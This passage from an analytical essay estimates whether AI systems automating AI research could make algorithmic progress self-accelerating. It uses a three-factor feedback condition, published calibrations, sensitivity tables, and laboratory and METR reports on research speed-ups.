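The first factor, r, is the returns to research effort, which analysts estimate from past progress and inputs. The second, u, is how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, which no scaling law measures. The third, v, is how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. Scaling studies measure how strongly capability responds to training compute. This response equals v only if a better algorithm has the same effect as a proportional increase in compute.

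When AI systems do all the research and their number grows in proportion to A, u × v is 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1. Full automation is therefore not enough to meet the condition, and with an r of 0.7 progress would slow down. This contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion.

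### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues assume that A and research effort both triple each year, so they set r to 1. They set v to 6.5, the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on the logarithm of compute. The condition then requires u to exceed 1/6.5, which means that each ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research effort by more than that.

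They measure AI's contribution from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time did not conclusively show that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain in the system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. That is a gain of (ln 4)/16, or about 9 per cent, per point. The product of the three factors is 0.56, so the condition is not met.

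Cunningham and colleagues call this a very rough calibration and think the fourfold figure is probably too high. The figures also come from different models, since the staff were describing Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. An average over 16 points can also hide a rising trend. The authors expect u to be increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

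### Other values for the same condition

Only the first row of this table is the published calibration. The other rows are new calculations, made by putting different published values into the same condition and still assuming that effort triples each year.

| Assumptions | Effort needed per ECI point | Effort observed per ECI point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grows 3-fold a year, v = 6.5 | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
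| A grows 10-fold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Labour is a third of research effort | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |
| Both of these changes | 7% | 3% | 0.39 |
| A grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% | 0.47 |
| A grows 5.9-fold a year, v = 4.0 | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| A grows 1.7-fold a year, v = 6.5 | 33% | 9% | 0.26 |

If growth is tenfold, as Anson Ho estimates for the whole development process, the conclusion reverses. The correction in the third row works in the other direction, because staff reported how much more they got done themselves, while research effort also includes experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With that weight in a Cobb–Douglas function, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per point. This correction is hard to avoid unless laboratories can easily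 replace experiments with labour.

The tenfold row implies faster progress than the best models made on the ECI. The product of r and v equals the number of ECI points that better algorithms add each year, divided by the growth rate of effort. Tenfold growth in A with a v of 6.5 implies 15 points a year from algorithms alone, and compute growing 4.5-fold would add almost 10 more. The best models gained about 13 points a year on average, and 16 after April 2024. The last two rows of the table avoid this inconsistency by dividing the recorded 13 points between compute and algorithms, which puts the threshold between 15 and 33 per cent. The tenfold estimate could still be right if the index misses much of the progress that matters for research, but then the index is a poor unit for the whole calculation.

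Growth in output and growth in effort must also be measured over the same period. The threefold growth in A comes from models from 2012 to 2023, whereas the figures for staff and chips mostly describe the years since 2022. If effort doubled each year in the earlier period, r would be 1.6 and the threshold about 10 per cent. Effort may have grown faster still since AI agents began to be used in the research. If it now grows fivefold a year, even tenfold growth in A gives a threshold of 11 per cent, above the observed 9 per cent.

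Scale-dependent progress is a more basic problem, because v then differs from the effect of compute. In the extreme formula C = min(A, T) × T, v drops to zero once A exceeds T. The 2.5-fold row uses Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for frontier pre-training, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues, but progress on fixed compute could be slower. Cunningham and colleagues add a term to the condition for changes in v as A grows. They guess that this term is close to zero because the index has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but they concede that the inference fails if progress depends on scale.

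The condition can also hold for a while and then fail. Suppose two processes each take half the compute of a training run and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced that process's compute to zero, A would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI is likely to help most where programs can easily check the results.

### A check from research budgets

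There is a second way to estimate u that doesn't rely on staff surveys. With effective AI labour written as C^γ × K, as before, the cost-share argument gives u = γ × S_K, where S_K is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Since γ is the exponent of the trade-off between training and inference compute, 1 to 2, divided by 6.5, multiplying by v removes the 6.5 again, and with it the arbitrary unit of the index. The condition becomes

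r × (1 to 2) × S_K > 1

If r is 1, the product can exceed 1 at the upper value of the exponent only if inference for AI researchers takes more than half of the research budget. At the lower value, even the whole budget would not be enough. If experiments kept two thirds of the budget, S_K could not exceed one third, and the product could not exceed 0.67 even at the upper value. A higher r would raise this limit.

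In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models research as many tasks that cannot fully replace each other. In the short run, one per cent more machine intelligence speeds up progress by one per cent times the machines' share of research spending. This share falls as machines get better at the tasks they already do, because the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck. It rises when machines take over new tasks. A laboratory could therefore move towards the threshold by automating more kinds of work, but not simply by making its agents better at writing code.

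Spending on agents is rising quickly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices outside customers pay. That was 62 per cent more than in September, and twice the cost of an eight-hour day at the $150 an hour METR used in its study of the training contest. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, so S_K can't be calculated from these figures, but they suggest that a value measured a year earlier would be far too low.

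### Faster progress below the threshold

AI can speed up research a great deal without meeting the condition. Suppose that growth in staff and compute would support growth in A at a rate g without any feedback, and write P for the product r × u × v. Each advance in A adds research effort, which produces a further but smaller advance, and the total eventually settles at

g / (1 − P)

AI's help would make algorithms improve 2.3 times as fast (in logarithmic terms) if P were 0.56, and 1.2 times as fast if P were 0.19. The faster pace would last only as long as the outside inputs kept growing. If P rose above 1, the pace would not level off until something lowered one of the three factors.

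### How other forecasts use a research production function

Some forecasts don't use a production function. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* instead multiplies current trends. Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, pre-training algorithms improve threefold, and post-training adds another factor of three, according to an informal estimate from Anthropic. Together these are equivalent to increasing training compute more than 30-fold each year. This is a reasonable short-term extrapolation, but it can't show what would happen if the inputs behind one trend stopped growing or if AI systems multiplied the research effort.

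Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) was an early formal model of how AI progress might accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues count it among the foundations of the economics of AI progress. Later models add feedback between sectors. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a technological loop, in which progress in one field helps research in another, and an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research.

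Connections between fields can determine whether progress slows down or accelerates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a one per cent improvement in either software or chip design raises that field's own flow of improvements by 0.6 per cent and the other field's flow by 0.5 per cent. To keep growing at a steady percentage rate, a field needs its flow of improvements to rise by one per cent for every one per cent improvement in its technology. Either field would therefore slow down on its own, but when both technologies improve by one per cent together, each flow rises by 1.1 per cent and both fields accelerate.

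In a simulation based on trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that software research is fully automated, along with 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The model then reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that quantities in it become infinite in finite time. Physical limits rule that out, so the result shows that growth would accelerate strongly under these assumptions, but not where it would end.

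The feedback loops outside software may be stronger but slower. Forethought puts the chance that a loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These figures are judgements, not estimates from data. New chip designs and factories take years, whereas a laboratory can use a better model for research almost immediately.

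Chan and colleagues calculate how fast a software loop might run after full automation. With their average exponents, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

That figure depends on more than r. If both exponents were half as large, r would still be 1.39, but reaching the tenfold pace would take about 32 months. If labour has a weight of only one third because experimental compute is fixed, λ effectively falls to 0.47, and each doubling takes about 46 per cent longer than the last. Chan and colleagues leave compute and data out of this calculation for simplicity, but discuss both as possible bottlenecks.

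They also estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and models in one test of AI research produced around 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies have a few thousand researchers, and nobody has tested the law of motion on such a large jump. Chan and colleagues note that past tests of these models covered growth of only a few per cent a year.

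*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to treating better researchers as equivalent to more researchers. That assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. The paper separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. It expresses each part of the feedback as the ratio of an observable growth rate to the growth of research inputs. This avoids the need for a single index of AI labour but still requires data on inputs, which companies rarely publish.

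### What the laboratories report

The most independent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on staff interviews and the scores of unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change and attributes most of it to AI. stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser* puts AI's share at perhaps 80 per cent, a figure METR considers uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers can't check METR's reasoning.

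The 1.9 applies to the whole index, including the gains from larger training runs. In the earlier division of 13 points a year, compute contributed 6 and algorithms 7. If the total rose to 25 while compute still added 6, algorithms would add 19, about 2.7 times as much as before. These figures are for the best models of all companies, so they only illustrate the size of the effect at Anthropic. If the new pace had already settled, a P of about 0.6 would be enough to explain it. But a single year of data can't distinguish a new steady pace from the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

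*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But compounding requires P to stay above 1, and doubled speed alone does not show that it will.

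Staff report much larger gains than the index shows. The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had estimated half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. If productivity really doubled and labour were the only input, u would exceed 15 per cent as long as the new model was less than 4.5 ECI points better than Mythos 5. If labour were a third of research effort, the gap would have to be under 1.5 points. Comparing successive models is more informative about the present than the average since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it relies entirely on self-reports. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because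 of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of their team's compute or, separately, 40 per cent of its headcount. In a Cobb–Douglas function with two thirds of the weight on compute, these losses are equivalent to agents raising research effort by about 27 and 19 per cent respectively. A fourfold gain in labour would raise it by only 59 per cent. The researchers' answers are still opinions, but the question makes them consider what the agents are worth to the whole team, not only how much faster they do their own work.

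Part of the difference arises because agents are much better at some research tasks than others. People can save a great deal of time on the tasks agents do well, while the remaining tasks still hold up the project. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents complete on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for those of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts at monitoring training runs but in only 25 per cent at writing code for inference and serving.

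### Figures that would narrow the range

A measurement of u would be the most useful addition, because its plausible values differ at least threefold and it is probably changing fastest. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure the gain from extra capability. A laboratory could give similar teams successive models and compare their progress. This would measure the effect per ECI point on research itself rather than on how fast people feel they are working.

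The next most useful data would be research spending on staff, experiments and inference at several dates, with a price index. This would provide S_K and the growth of effort for the same years, which would improve the estimates of r and u. Companies could also publish the training compute of models released since 2024 and measure algorithmic efficiency at several scales. Measuring efficiency at several scales would separate v from the effect of compute. The present calibration assumes the two are equal.

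A survey of research managers would cost less. It could ask how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they answered 1.15 times as fast with twice the researchers alone and 1.5 times as fast with both doubled, λ would be 0.58 and labour's weight would be about a third.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures, along with the share of research contributions that AI systems produce, to officials and outside auditors. OpenAI also supports mandatory reporting. There is a safety argument for secrecy as well as a commercial one. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the redactions by arguing that explaining the speed-up would help others go faster. That argument is strong for descriptions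 of research methods but much weaker for growth rates and budget shares, which would do little to help a competitor build a better model.
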